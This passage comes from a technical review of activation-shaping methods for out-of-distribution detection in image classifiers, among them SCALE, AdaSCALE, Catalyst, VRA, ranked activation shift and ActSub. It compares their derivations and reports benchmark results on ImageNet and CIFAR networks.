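Scaling therefore helps only because r differs between inputs. If every input had the same large factor, the energy score would rank inputs by their largest logit. On the far-OOD sets for ImageNet, Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 38.20% for the largest logit, 38.40% for energy and 16.53% for SCALE.

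### What clipping and scaling have in common

Clipping and scaling may both work because they penalize inputs with most of their activation in a few units. Clipping removes a large part of such an input's total activation, and scaling gives the input a small factor. The unfamiliar input in the five-unit network has 8 of its 9 points of activation in one unit. A ceiling of 2 removes 6 of those 9 points, and r takes its lowest possible value.

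This reconciliation is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result. However, Kim and colleagues interpret r similarly, connecting its lower values on OOD inputs with the few very strong activations that motivated ReAct.

The methods still respond to different properties of the activations. If all of an input's activations double, r stays the same, but a fixed ceiling can remove more. An input with activations 8, 8, 4, 4 and 0 has the same r as the familiar input, yet a ceiling of 2 would cut its total from 24 to 8. An input with activations 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.8 has an r of 1, and the same ceiling would remove nothing. Measuring r and the share removed by clipping on the same photographs would show how much the two methods overlap.

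### The argument for scaling over pruning

Xu and colleagues support SCALE with a proposition about normally distributed activations. Suppose that an input's penultimate values have mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If μ/σ is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, then for some range of percentiles

Q_p/Q is lower for ID inputs, so r is higher for them.

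Pruning removes a share 1 − Q_p/Q of the total activation. Under the proposition, this share is larger for familiar inputs, so pruning should bring their scores closer to those of unfamiliar inputs. Scaling should move the scores further apart because familiar inputs get a larger scaling factor.

The condition held in the original measurements, where μ/σ on a ResNet-50 was higher for ImageNet than for each of five OOD test sets. Xu and colleagues also ran chi-square tests of the normal distribution, which gave average p-values from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. They accept the distribution because these values exceed 0.05, but that only means the tests didn't reject it. The percentiles from the ReAct experiments showed a much longer tail of high activations than a rectified Gaussian has. Part of that tail could come from pooling inputs with different values of μ and σ.

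The proof compares two averages:

1. After the ReLU, the average activation is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).
2. The average activation above the p-th percentile is μ + Cσ. Here C = φ(z_p)/(1 − p/100), and z_p is the p-th percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. The ratio r is the first average divided by (1 − p/100) times the average in step 2.

To simplify, Xu and colleagues then drop the term σφ(μ/σ) and replace 1/(1 + Cσ/μ) with 1 − Cσ/μ. This approximation to the fraction is accurate only if Cσ/μ is small. At p = 85, C is 1.55. If μ/σ is 1.5, close to the value that fits the lower ReAct percentiles, the original fraction is 0.49 and its replacement is −0.04.

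The same result follows without these approximations. Differentiating the exact expression shows that r rises with μ/σ whenever C is greater than φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ), and C meets this condition whenever the p-th percentile is above zero. So if the assumptions hold, familiar inputs have a higher r at every useful percentile.

The conclusion about pruning is less secure than the one about scaling. Scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from the bias term, while pruning changes logits by different amounts that depend on the weights of the deleted units. Xu and colleagues use ReAct's argument that logits fall in proportion to activations to infer how scores change. That argument requires the weights for each class to sum to a positive number.

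The experimental evidence on pruning is also mixed. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without scaling, but pruning alone improved detection in the original ASH tests.

### Choosing the percentile

SCALE works best when Q_p covers about 15% of the units. Xu and colleagues varied p for a ResNet-50 on the far-OOD sets. The last column is a calculation from the normal model and shows how many times larger the factor is for an input with μ/σ = 1.5 than for one with μ/σ = 1:

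| p | Units in Q_p | FPR95 | AUROC | Ratio of factors in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 717 | 24.08% | 94.43% | 1.2 |
| 75 | 512 | 20.20% | 95.61% | 1.3 |
| 85 | 307 | 16.53% | 96.53% | 1.7 |
| 90 | 205 | 18.58% | 96.20% | 2.2 |
| 95 | 102 | 32.42% | 93.28% | 4.5 |

Every setting in the table improves on energy's 38.40%, but on the near-OOD sets, p = 95 raised FPR95 to 78.62%, ten points above energy.

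Under Xu and colleagues' formula, C rises with p throughout, from 1.06 at p = 65 to 1.55 at 85 and 2.06 at 95, so it can't explain the decline at high percentiles. They nevertheless attribute the decline partly to C, which they describe as falling rapidly beyond p = 95. They also suggest that r becomes unreliable when it depends on so few units, which is more plausible.

The model suggests another possible cause. As p increases, differences in r grow and eventually outweigh differences in the largest logit. At p = 95, an input with μ/σ = 1 would need a logit 4.5 times as large to match the score of an input with μ/σ = 1.5. The detector then ranks inputs almost entirely by how evenly their activation is spread and loses most of the information in the output weights.

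### How much does pruning cost?

In the original comparison, dropping the pruning step modestly improved results. On the four-dataset suite with a ResNet-50, SCALE had an average FPR95 of 20.05%, compared with 22.80% for ASH-S. ASH-S was slightly better on Textures, at 11.93% against 12.93%. On the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, the two were almost equal, at 16.53% for SCALE and 16.86% for ASH-S. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE scored 17.84% and ASH-S 21.12%.

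Guglielmo and Masana then tested SCALE's assumption on the four main OpenOOD set-ups. It failed in three, where μ/σ was higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. When they compared Q_p/Q directly in those three set-ups, it was higher for ID inputs at most percentiles, the reverse of what SCALE needs. They conclude that pruning separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles. The three exceptions are probably the ResNet-18 networks trained on smaller datasets, since Xu and colleagues found that the assumption holds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

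The detection results only partly agree with this analysis. Guglielmo and Masana tuned p separately for each method, and their average AUROCs differ from energy's by these amounts:

| Training data | Network | Pruning alone (ASH-P) | Scaling alone (SCALE) | Both (ASH-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | −0.53 | −4.82 | −7.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | +0.19 | +1.14 | +1.37 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | +0.51 | +2.78 | +3.00 |
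| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | +1.41 | +6.39 | +5.65 |

Scaling has a much larger effect than pruning in every row, whether it helps or harms. On three of the four datasets, scaling accounts for most of the gain from ASH-S, as Xu and colleagues argued. But the claim that pruning is harmful doesn't hold in general, because pruning alone helps a little on those three datasets, and adding it to scaling makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

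If SCALE's assumption fails on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it is surprising that SCALE beats pruning there. Tuning may have selected one of the percentiles at which r still favours familiar inputs. Alternatively, familiar images with a low largest logit may tend to have evenly spread activation, which averages would not show. Scaling would then raise the scores of familiar inputs that the detector would otherwise reject. Measuring the correlation between r and the largest logit within ID data would test this.

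On CIFAR-10, SCALE can help one network and hurt another, even when the unfamiliar images are the same. With SVHN's house numbers as the OOD set, Xu and colleagues found that SCALE raised the AUROC of a DenseNet-101 from 93.99% to 98.72%, while Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 from 91.04% to 84.89%. The architecture alone may not explain the difference, because SCALE helped a ResNet-18 that Hassan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, cutting its average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 35.50% to 21.05%. Anyone using SCALE would need to check r on their own network, and they can't tell from ID data alone whether unfamiliar inputs will have a lower r.

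### AdaSCALE: a percentile for each input

SCALE computes a separate factor for each input but uses the same percentile p for all of them. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) also varies p. A higher p makes r larger, so AdaSCALE uses a high p for inputs that seem familiar and a low p for those that seem unfamiliar.

To estimate familiarity, AdaSCALE changes the image slightly and measures how much the strongest activations move. Regmi found that they move more for OOD images. With the default settings, the procedure is as follows:

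1. Use gradients to find the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the predicted class, and shift each of them by 0.5 on the network's input scale.
2. Run the altered image through the network. Add up the absolute changes in the 1% of units that were most active for the original image, and call the sum D.
3. Compute 10 × D plus a correction term, which is the sum of the altered image's activations over the original image's top 5% of units.
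4. Find the share F of ID validation images whose result from step 3 is no higher than this input's.
5. Set p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), then compute r with this percentile and scale as SCALE does.

With limits of 60 and 85, an input with F = 0.2 gets p = 80 and an input with F = 0.9 gets p = 62.5. If both inputs have μ/σ = 1 in the normal model, SCALE gives them equal factors, while AdaSCALE makes the more stable input's factor 2.3 times as large as the other's.

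The correction term tends to be higher for ID inputs, so it works against D. Regmi includes it to stop the scaling factor from overwhelming the logits, which is also a risk at high values of p in SCALE. Removing the term raised average FPR95 over eight ImageNet networks from 30.11% to 42.63% on far-OOD sets. D is also a poor detector by itself. With a ResNet-50 on the near-OOD sets, it had an FPR95 of 79.81% when used alone, compared with 59.43% when used to set the percentile.

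With the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE lowered far-OOD FPR95 from SCALE's 21.44% to 17.84% and near-OOD FPR95 from 67.76% to 58.98%. SCALE's figures differ from those originally reported because Regmi added a dataset to each group. Across all eight networks, average far-OOD FPR95 fell from 50.56% to 30.11%, but this overstates the benefit of a variable percentile because three of the networks can have negative activations, for which SCALE's ratio breaks down. Across the five networks with rectified activations, the average fell from 28.0% to 21.6%.

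Kim and colleagues found the reverse on rectified networks. Their average covers five near- and far-OOD sets:

| Network | FPR95, SCALE | FPR95, AdaSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.97% | 47.66% |
| ResNet-101 | 38.73% | 46.79% |
| MobileNetV2 | 47.43% | 59.47% |

A variant of AdaSCALE that scales the logits instead did better than this but still worse than SCALE. The two comparisons use slightly different test sets, and both come from researchers proposing a competing method. AdaSCALE also has more settings than SCALE, which allows more differences in tuning. AdaSCALE's advantage over SCALE on rectified networks is uncertain until someone finds the cause of the disagreement.

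AdaSCALE's results on CIFAR-10 are weaker than those of some other recent methods. *DAVIS* (2026) describes a method that adds information from the preceding layer to the penultimate activations. Combined with DICE, this method had an FPR95 of 14.98% on a DenseNet-101, compared with 40.03% for AdaSCALE. But on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE was 4.52 points better.

The procedure needs few familiar images. Reducing the ID validation set from 5,000 images to ten raised far-OOD FPR95 only from 17.84% to 18.25%. However, it needs a second pass through the network, and finding the least influential pixels requires gradients. Choosing the pixels at random worked about as well and takes less computation.

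### Anti-coherence: evidence against the predicted class

The scaling factor r does not depend on the output weights. Two inputs with the same activation values in different units get the same r, even if the active units support one class for the first input and have conflicting effects for the second. Kim and colleagues correct for this with a term they call anti-coherence.

They divide the contributions to the largest logit into those that raise it, with total C₊, and those that lower it, with total size C₋. Anti-coherence is the share that lowers it:

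A = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋)

The method then multiplies the activations by exp(r − λA), where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two inputs both have a largest logit of 4. The first has contributions of +5 and −1, so A is 0.17. The second has contributions of +12 and −8, so A is 0.40. With λ = 1, the correction reduces the first input's scaling factor by 15% and the second's by 33%.

In the networks Kim and colleagues examined, A tended to be higher for OOD inputs. DICE discards much of this signal because it removes the weights that contribute negatively on ID data. The two findings are compatible, since DICE changes the logits of all classes and A concerns only the predicted class.

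On rectified ImageNet networks, the correction adds little to SCALE. It raised AUROC from 90.24% to 90.65% on a ResNet-50 and from 86.66% to 87.27% on a MobileNetV2. Its effect was much larger on the CIFAR-10 network where scaling had failed:

| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.64% | 40.38% |
| SCALE | 86.21% | 44.13% |
| SCALE with anti-coherence | 91.62% | 40.68% |

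When r is misleading, A can still separate the inputs, but FPR95 is no better than with plain energy, and on CIFAR-100 the method did worse than several simpler ones. The full method also computes r from absolute values, so that scaling can be used on networks with negative activations. This leaves r unchanged on networks with rectified activations.

### Catalyst: scaling the score

Catalyst, from Hassan and colleagues, leaves the logits alone and multiplies the finished score. Its factor comes from the layer just before the penultimate activations, where each unit of a ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 map of values that the network then averages. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each map, clips it at a ceiling c, and adds up the results over all units:

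γ = Σ min(statistic of unit i, c)

new score = γ × original score

SCALE's r measures how evenly the activation is spread, regardless of its overall level. Catalyst's γ also depends on the level, but the ceiling stops a few strong units from dominating it. An input gets a high γ only if many units are active, so Catalyst, like SCALE, penalizes inputs whose activation is concentrated in a few units.

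In the five-unit network, γ is 6 for the familiar input and 3 for the unfamiliar one when it is computed from the activations themselves with a ceiling of 2. Multiplying the energy scores by γ gives 27.3 and 15.9, so the familiar input correctly scores higher. If ReAct first clips the activations at 2, the scores are 27.3 and 6.9.

The combination with ReAct also gives the best results on real networks. These are average FPR95s on the four-dataset suite:

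| Method | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57.20% | 57.48% | 58.87% | 50.68% |
| ReAct | 32.24% | 30.77% | 48.91% | 35.99% |
| SCALE | 27.02% | 21.89% | 34.28% | 28.06% |
| Catalyst, mean | 31.92% | 28.42% | 36.71% | 29.54% |
| Catalyst, mean, with ReAct | 19.84% | 17.02% | 30.81% | 25.43% |
| Catalyst, maximum, with ReAct | 20.16% | 17.64% | 29.33% | 24.52% |

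By itself, Catalyst with the mean does worse than SCALE on all four networks. With the maximum, it does slightly better than SCALE on MobileNet-v2, with an error of 33.15%, and worse on the other three. Adding ReAct lowers Catalyst's error by 4 to 12 points. The combination would help little if clipping and scaling worked for exactly the same reason, so clipping the activations that produce the logits must supply partly different information from measuring how many units are active.

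Hassan and colleagues argue that averaging the maps discards useful information, and that Catalyst recovers it. The ImageNet results give little support to this explanation, because the mean of a map, which is the penultimate activation, works about as well as the maximum. The maximum matters more for the CIFAR networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Catalyst with ReAct had an FPR95 of 19.88% using the mean and 13.19% using the maximum, compared with 21.05% for SCALE.

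The mathematical argument for Catalyst is also limited. Hassan and colleagues prove that multiplying by γ widens the gap between the average ID and OOD scores if three conditions hold: γ is on average at least as large for ID inputs, both average scores are at least 1, and γ is uncorrelated with the original score. But a wider gap does not necessarily improve detection, since doubling every score widens the gap without changing any ranking. The third condition is also doubtful, because strong activations tend to raise both γ and the energy score.

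Adding γ to the score worked about as well, at its best setting, as multiplying the score by γ. With a ResNet-50, however, that setting put the ceiling at or below the first percentile of ID values, and small changes to the setting had large effects. When the ceiling is that low, almost every active unit adds the same amount, so γ is close to a count of active units.

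## Can the best change to the activations be derived?

ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE started from rules that researchers chose by hand. Another approach is to state what a change should achieve and then solve for the change that achieves it best. If each activation changes independently of the others, the solution is a curve g that replaces an activation z with g(z). ReAct's curve, for example, rises up to the ceiling and is flat beyond it.

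### VRA: how common is each value?

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, look for the curve that minimises

E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(z)] − E_OOD[g(z)])

E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD activations. The squared term penalises changes to ID activations, and the bracket after λ rewards a wide gap between the two averages. λ sets the balance between these two terms.

The curve can take any value at each z, so the problem splits into a separate one for every z. Let p_ID(z) and p_OOD(z) be the densities of the value z among ID and OOD activations. The part of the objective that depends on g(z) is then

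(g(z) − z)² p_ID(z) − 2λ g(z)[p_ID(z) − p_OOD(z)]

Setting its derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives the solution:

g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z))

The best curve raises values that are more common on ID inputs and lowers values that are more common on OOD inputs. With λ = 0.5, a value half as common on OOD inputs as on ID inputs rises by 0.25, and a value three times as common falls by 1.

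When Xu, Lian and colleagues estimated the densities for ImageNet and several OOD sets, the curve lowered both very low and very high activations and raised those in between. ReAct changes only the high ones. A real detector can't compute g* because it doesn't know p_OOD, so VRA, short for variational rectified activation, imitates the curve with two thresholds, α and β:

- Activations below α become 0.
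- Activations from α to β stay as they are.
- Activations above β become β.

A variant called VRA+ also adds a constant to the middle range. Each unit has its own two thresholds, set at fixed percentiles of its ID activations. The researchers chose the percentiles using images of pure noise. They tried only percentiles from 50 to 70 for α, so VRA deletes at least half of ID activations.

In the constructed five-unit network, applying thresholds of 1.5 and 2 to every unit changes the familiar input's activations to 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the unfamiliar input's to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. Their energy scores are then 4.02 and 1.69, a difference of 2.33, which is slightly larger than the 2.24 from clipping at 2 alone.

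On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, VRA improved on ReAct's average FPR95, but not on every test set:

| Test set | ReAct | VRA | VRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38% | 15.70% | 15.48% |
| SUN | 24.20% | 26.94% | 23.50% |
| Places | 33.85% | 37.85% | 34.62% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 21.47% | 19.66% |
| Average | 31.43% | 25.49% | 23.31% |

Without Textures, VRA's average would be slightly worse than ReAct's. VRA's lead over ReAct is also smaller on OpenOOD v1.5, where *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs of 77.91% for VRA and 77.38% for ReAct on the near-OOD sets, and 94.36% for VRA and 93.67% for ReAct on the far-OOD sets.

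The CIFAR results are less consistent. In the original tests on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, VRA lowered average FPR95 from 26.55% to 17.74%. For CIFAR-100, the main results list an FPR95 of 47.12%, but the paper's comparison of scores shows that this figure comes from pairing VRA with ODIN's score. With the energy score, VRA's FPR95 was 53.24%, worse than DICE's 49.72%. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 network, Kim and colleagues found nearly equal AUROCs for VRA (89.39%) and ReAct (89.32%), both slightly below plain energy's 89.64%.

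The objective doesn't include the output weights, so, as with ReAct's derivation, a wider difference in average activation may not produce a wider difference in the logits. Xu, Lian and colleagues partly address this with another variant, VRA++, which adds the sum of the altered activations to the energy score. That sum is the quantity the objective is designed to separate. On ImageNet, VRA++ lowered FPR95 to 18.63%.

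### Optimal feature shaping: how much does each value contribute?

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, bring the output weights into the objective. They divide the range of activation values into K = 100 intervals of equal width. For each input, I_k is the total contribution to the largest logit from activations in interval k. The method multiplies every activation in that interval by a factor θ_k, so the largest logit, leaving out the bias, becomes

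θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … + θ_K I_K

This assumes that the predicted class stays the same. The best factors maximise the difference between the ID and OOD averages of this sum. Multiplying all the factors by ten would widen the difference tenfold without improving detection, so Zhao and colleagues require the squares of the factors to add up to K. The solution makes each θ_k proportional to

E_ID[I_k] − E_OOD[I_k]

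For a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD data, the resulting curve resembles those of ReAct and VRA. The main difference is that VRA sets low values to zero, while this curve multiplies them by a negative number.

Since the OOD average is normally unknown, Zhao and colleagues drop it and make θ_k proportional to E_ID[I_k] alone. Suppose three intervals, covering low, middle and high activations, have average ID contributions of −1, 4 and 2. The factors are then −0.38, 1.51 and 0.76. An average familiar input's largest logit rises from 5 to 7.94. An unfamiliar input with contributions of −1, 1 and 4 goes from 4 to 4.91, so the difference between the two logits grows from 1 to about 3. High activations contribute less in total than middle ones, partly because they are rare, so they get a smaller factor.

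The optimal change depends on how the intervals are drawn. Splitting the middle interval in the example into two halves that contribute 2 each gives both halves the same factor as the high interval, even though the network is unchanged. Equal widths are a reasonable convention, but intervals containing equal numbers of activations would produce a different curve.

Zhao and colleagues justify dropping the OOD average by considering two cases. If OOD inputs closely resemble ID inputs, the two sets of average contributions should have similar proportions, and if OOD inputs are very different, their contributions should be small. Their measurements on the ResNet-50 support this argument for most test sets but not for the hardest one. In the table, each set of average contributions is treated as a vector. The angles are calculated from the two columns before them and show how far the direction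 of the factors computed without OOD data is from that of the best factors.

| OOD data | Length relative to ID | Cosine with ID | Angle | AUROC, OOD data known | AUROC, ID data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | about 12° | 96.53% | 96.63% |
| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | about 20° | 78.69% | 78.59% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | about 50° | 70.19% | 59.33% |

ImageNet-O contains images selected because they mislead classifiers. Their contributions are so similar to those of ID inputs that subtracting one from the other leaves little, and the simplified method ignores most of what is left.

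For the other sets, knowing the OOD data hardly helps. This seems to conflict with a test by Xu, Lian and colleagues, who computed g* from histograms of all the ID and OOD test data and obtained an FPR95 of 3.50% on ImageNet. Using a random 1% of the data gave 13.09%. The results probably differ because their test used separate histograms for each unit, just as VRA uses separate thresholds. Fitting thousands of separate curves to labelled ID and OOD data is close to training a classifier to tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues fit one curve for all units, so their method can learn much less from the data.

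A single curve's performance also seems to have a fairly low limit. Even when Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve to the OOD data of each test set, its AUROC averaged 93.8% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. SCALE, which isn't a single curve because its factor depends on all of an input's activations, averages 95.71% on the same four without using any such data.

The curve can be simple. On a ResNet-50, ten or fewer intervals gave most of the improvement. With one interval, the method only deletes the top and bottom 0.1% of activation values, but it still did much better than the plain energy score. The bottom values are close to zero anyway, so nearly all of that gain must come from deleting the highest values, about two per familiar image.

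The method's average FPR95 over eight OOD sets was 39.75% on the ResNet-50, compared with 60.97% for energy, 42.29% for ReAct, 37.97% for VRA and 34.70% for ASH-S. Its advantage is consistency across networks, as Kim and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 84.74% on ten ImageNet networks of varied design, against 82.05% for ReAct, 73.91% for energy and 67.83% for VRA. On their CIFAR-10 network it did worse than energy, at 88.75% against 89.64%. Zhao and colleagues had concluded that changing activations seems ineffective on such small datasets.

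### The best curve depends on the unfamiliar inputs

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* solves for the curve under different assumptions about OOD activations. Its objective rewards a large difference between the whole ID and OOD distributions, not just their averages. It also rewards compression, meaning that the new value should contain little information about the original activation except whether the input is ID or OOD.

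When ID and OOD activations are both normally distributed, strong compression produces a curve that flattens at high values, like ReAct's, while weak compression produces one that falls at high values, like Zhao and colleagues'. If OOD activations instead have heavier tails, the curve sets low values to zero, as VRA and ASH do. Each hand-made rule can therefore be close to optimal for some kind of unfamiliar input, but none is optimal for every kind.

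The framework leads to a curve made of three straight segments, with seven parameters. On OpenOOD v1.5 with a ResNet-50, it had an AUROC of 78.15% on the near-OOD sets and 96.24% on the far-OOD sets, better than ReAct and VRA. But choosing seven parameters requires examples of OOD data. The researchers followed the benchmark's protocol and tuned the curve on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the far-OOD test sets. Part of the gain may therefore come from tuning on images similar to those in that test set.

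### Ranked activation shift: keeping only the order

Guglielmo and Masana avoid having to choose a curve. Their method, ranked activation shift (RAS), gives every input the same set of activation values:

1. Sort the activations of each ID input by size.
2. Average the values at each rank over the ID inputs. This gives a reference profile, with a typical strongest activation, a typical second-strongest one and so on.
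3. For a new input, replace its strongest activation with the first value of the profile, its second-strongest with the second value, and so on down to the weakest.
4. Compute the logits and the energy score from the new values.

In the five-unit network, let the familiar input supply the profile: 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Its own activations don't change. The unfamiliar input's strongest units are 5 and 4, so both get a 2. The other three units are tied at zero, and breaking the tie in unit order gives them 1, 1 and 0:

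| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.55 |
| Unfamiliar input, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 5.31 |
| Unfamiliar input, after RAS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.69 |

The familiar input now scores higher than the unfamiliar one, but by a smaller margin than with clipping at 2, which lowered the unfamiliar score to 2.31. RAS lowers the 8 but also activates two silent units that support class A.

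After RAS, every input's activations have the same total, maximum and spread, so inputs differ only in the order of their units. Doubling all of an input's activations therefore doesn't change its score. SCALE's factor would be the same for every input after this step, so it would be useless.

The order still affects the score through the output weights. For a fixed set of activation values, a class's logit is highest when the units rank in the same order by activation as by the class's weights. RAS therefore gives a high score when an input's order agrees well with the weights of at least one class. ASH-B uses only part of the order, namely which units are among the strongest.

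The order of the activations is nearly enough for the classifier to work as well as before. With RAS, a ResNet-50 classified 76.04% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.17% without it. The table shows average AUROC for detection on OpenOOD. Guglielmo and Masana tuned ReAct and SCALE on separate OOD data, while RAS has no settings to tune.

| Training data | Network | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
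|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.13% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 90.42% | 86.55% |

Of the three methods, only RAS beats energy in every row, but it is nearly four points behind SCALE on ImageNet. Discarding the size of activations makes a detector safer when size is misleading, but weakens it when size helps to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

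A small number of unlabelled ID images is enough to build a useful profile, and they needn't come from the training set. Guglielmo and Masana also tried a separate profile for each predicted class, but this didn't improve detection on ImageNet.

### Raising activations can help too

RAS lowers some activations and raises others. To find out which change matters, Guglielmo and Masana tested a version that only raises activations that are below the profile at their rank and one that only lowers those above it. The lowering version is the form of clipping with a ceiling for each rank that narrowed the energy scores in their earlier comparison. These are the average changes in AUROC, in points, compared with plain energy:

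| Training data | Raising only | Lowering only | Both (RAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

On ImageNet, raising activations helps slightly more than lowering them. The raising version leaves every unusually high activation in place, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that such activations are the whole problem.

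On ImageNet, the gain from making both changes is well below the sum of the separate gains, so the two effects overlap. Both changes bring an input's activations closer to the average profile, which removes differences in overall strength between inputs. The energy scores fit this explanation. On ImageNet, RAS reduced their standard deviation from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID inputs and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD inputs. The gap between the average ID and OOD scores also narrowed, from 4.85 to 4.39, but it grew relative to the spread, from about 1.4 to 1.7 pooled standard deviations.

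On CIFAR-10, the narrower spread didn't make up for the smaller gap. The standard deviation for ID inputs fell from 1.51 to 0.84, but the gap fell from 3.13 to 2.01 and became slightly smaller relative to the pooled spread. RAS raised the average OOD score by 0.70 because OOD inputs have weaker top activations than ID inputs on this network, and the profile strengthens them. Strengthening them removes useful evidence that an input is unfamiliar. The effect was worst for plain images, with AUROC falling by 2.97 points on SVHN's house numbers and by 1.95 points on MNIST's handwritten digits.

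The test doesn't separate high activations from low ones, because "below the profile" means low for that rank. In an input with weak activity, even the strongest activation may be below the profile, and the raising version then increases it. A cleaner test would raise only the lower-ranked activations.

VRA sets weak activations to zero, while RAS replaces them with typical values. Both methods discard the exact sizes of these activations, even though the changes seem opposite. Both could therefore help if those sizes vary between inputs for reasons that have little to do with familiarity.

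### Activation Subspaces: splitting activations by their effect on the logits

Optimal feature shaping treats an activation of 3 the same way in every unit. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses the output weights to split each input's activations into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that hardly does.

Some patterns of activation have no effect at all. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units but only 1,000 logits, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the activations can change without changing any logit. To find them, Zöngür and colleagues factorise the table of weights with a singular value decomposition:

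W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The matching singular value in Σ measures how strongly a direction affects the logits. The first k directions, which have the largest singular values, define the decisive part of the activations, and the rest define the insignificant part. The two parts add up to the original activations:

a = a_decisive + a_insignificant

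The method chooses k so that both parts have about the same average length on the training data.

The five-unit network has two logits, so k = 2 is enough to capture everything that affects them:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, decisive | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Familiar, insignificant | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.57 | −1.07 |
| Unfamiliar, decisive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
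| Unfamiliar, insignificant | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

Both insignificant parts produce logits of exactly zero. The decisive parts of the two inputs are fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, while the insignificant parts point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.92. A detector that uses only the logits can't detect the clearest difference between these two inputs.

Zöngür and colleagues argue that the same happens in real networks. Training pushes activations towards the directions that separate the known classes, and the trained network pushes the activations of unfamiliar inputs there too. The loss doesn't directly change activations in directions that don't affect the output, so these directions may keep more general information about the image. Training can still alter them indirectly, because all directions depend on the same earlier layers.

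The method, called ActSub, scores the parts separately:

- For the insignificant part, it computes the cosine similarity with the insignificant parts of a random 10% of the training images and averages the N highest values. The score is −log(1 − average similarity).
- For the decisive part, it applies an existing method, usually SCALE, and computes the energy score.

It raises the similarity score to a power λ, which the researchers tune on validation data, and multiplies it by the energy score. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD v1.5:

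| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.89% | 68.56% | 89.47% | 38.40% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 59.76% | 96.53% | 16.53% |
| Insignificant part only | 67.51% | 76.27% | 92.74% | 29.51% |
| Decisive part only, with SCALE | 84.90% | 56.39% | 93.58% | 29.31% |
| Both parts (ActSub) | 84.24% | 52.60% | 96.96% | 14.29% |

The insignificant part detects far-OOD inputs reasonably well but near-OOD inputs poorly. The decisive part gives the best near-OOD AUROC in the table but is worse than ordinary SCALE on far-OOD inputs. Combining the two parts makes up for both weaknesses, and most of the advantage over SCALE is on the near-OOD sets.

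Zöngür and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain to removing insignificant directions, which they say interfere with methods such as SCALE. These directions can change which units are most active, and so change the scaling factor, without changing the logits. Their ablation suggests that this explains only a small part of the gain. When they removed only the directions with no influence on the logits, near-OOD AUROC was 81.68%, barely above SCALE's 81.36%. Also removing directions with a weak influence raised it to 84.90%.

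One of those weak directions raises all logits by the same amount. Zöngür and colleagues found that it corresponds almost exactly to the smallest nonzero singular value, so it belongs to the insignificant part. Removing it makes the energy score depend less on the overall level of the logits. That could help on near-OOD sets and hurt on far-OOD sets, just as MSP does better than energy on near-OOD sets and worse on far-OOD sets in this benchmark. But the method also removes many other directions, so testing this explanation would require removing only this one.

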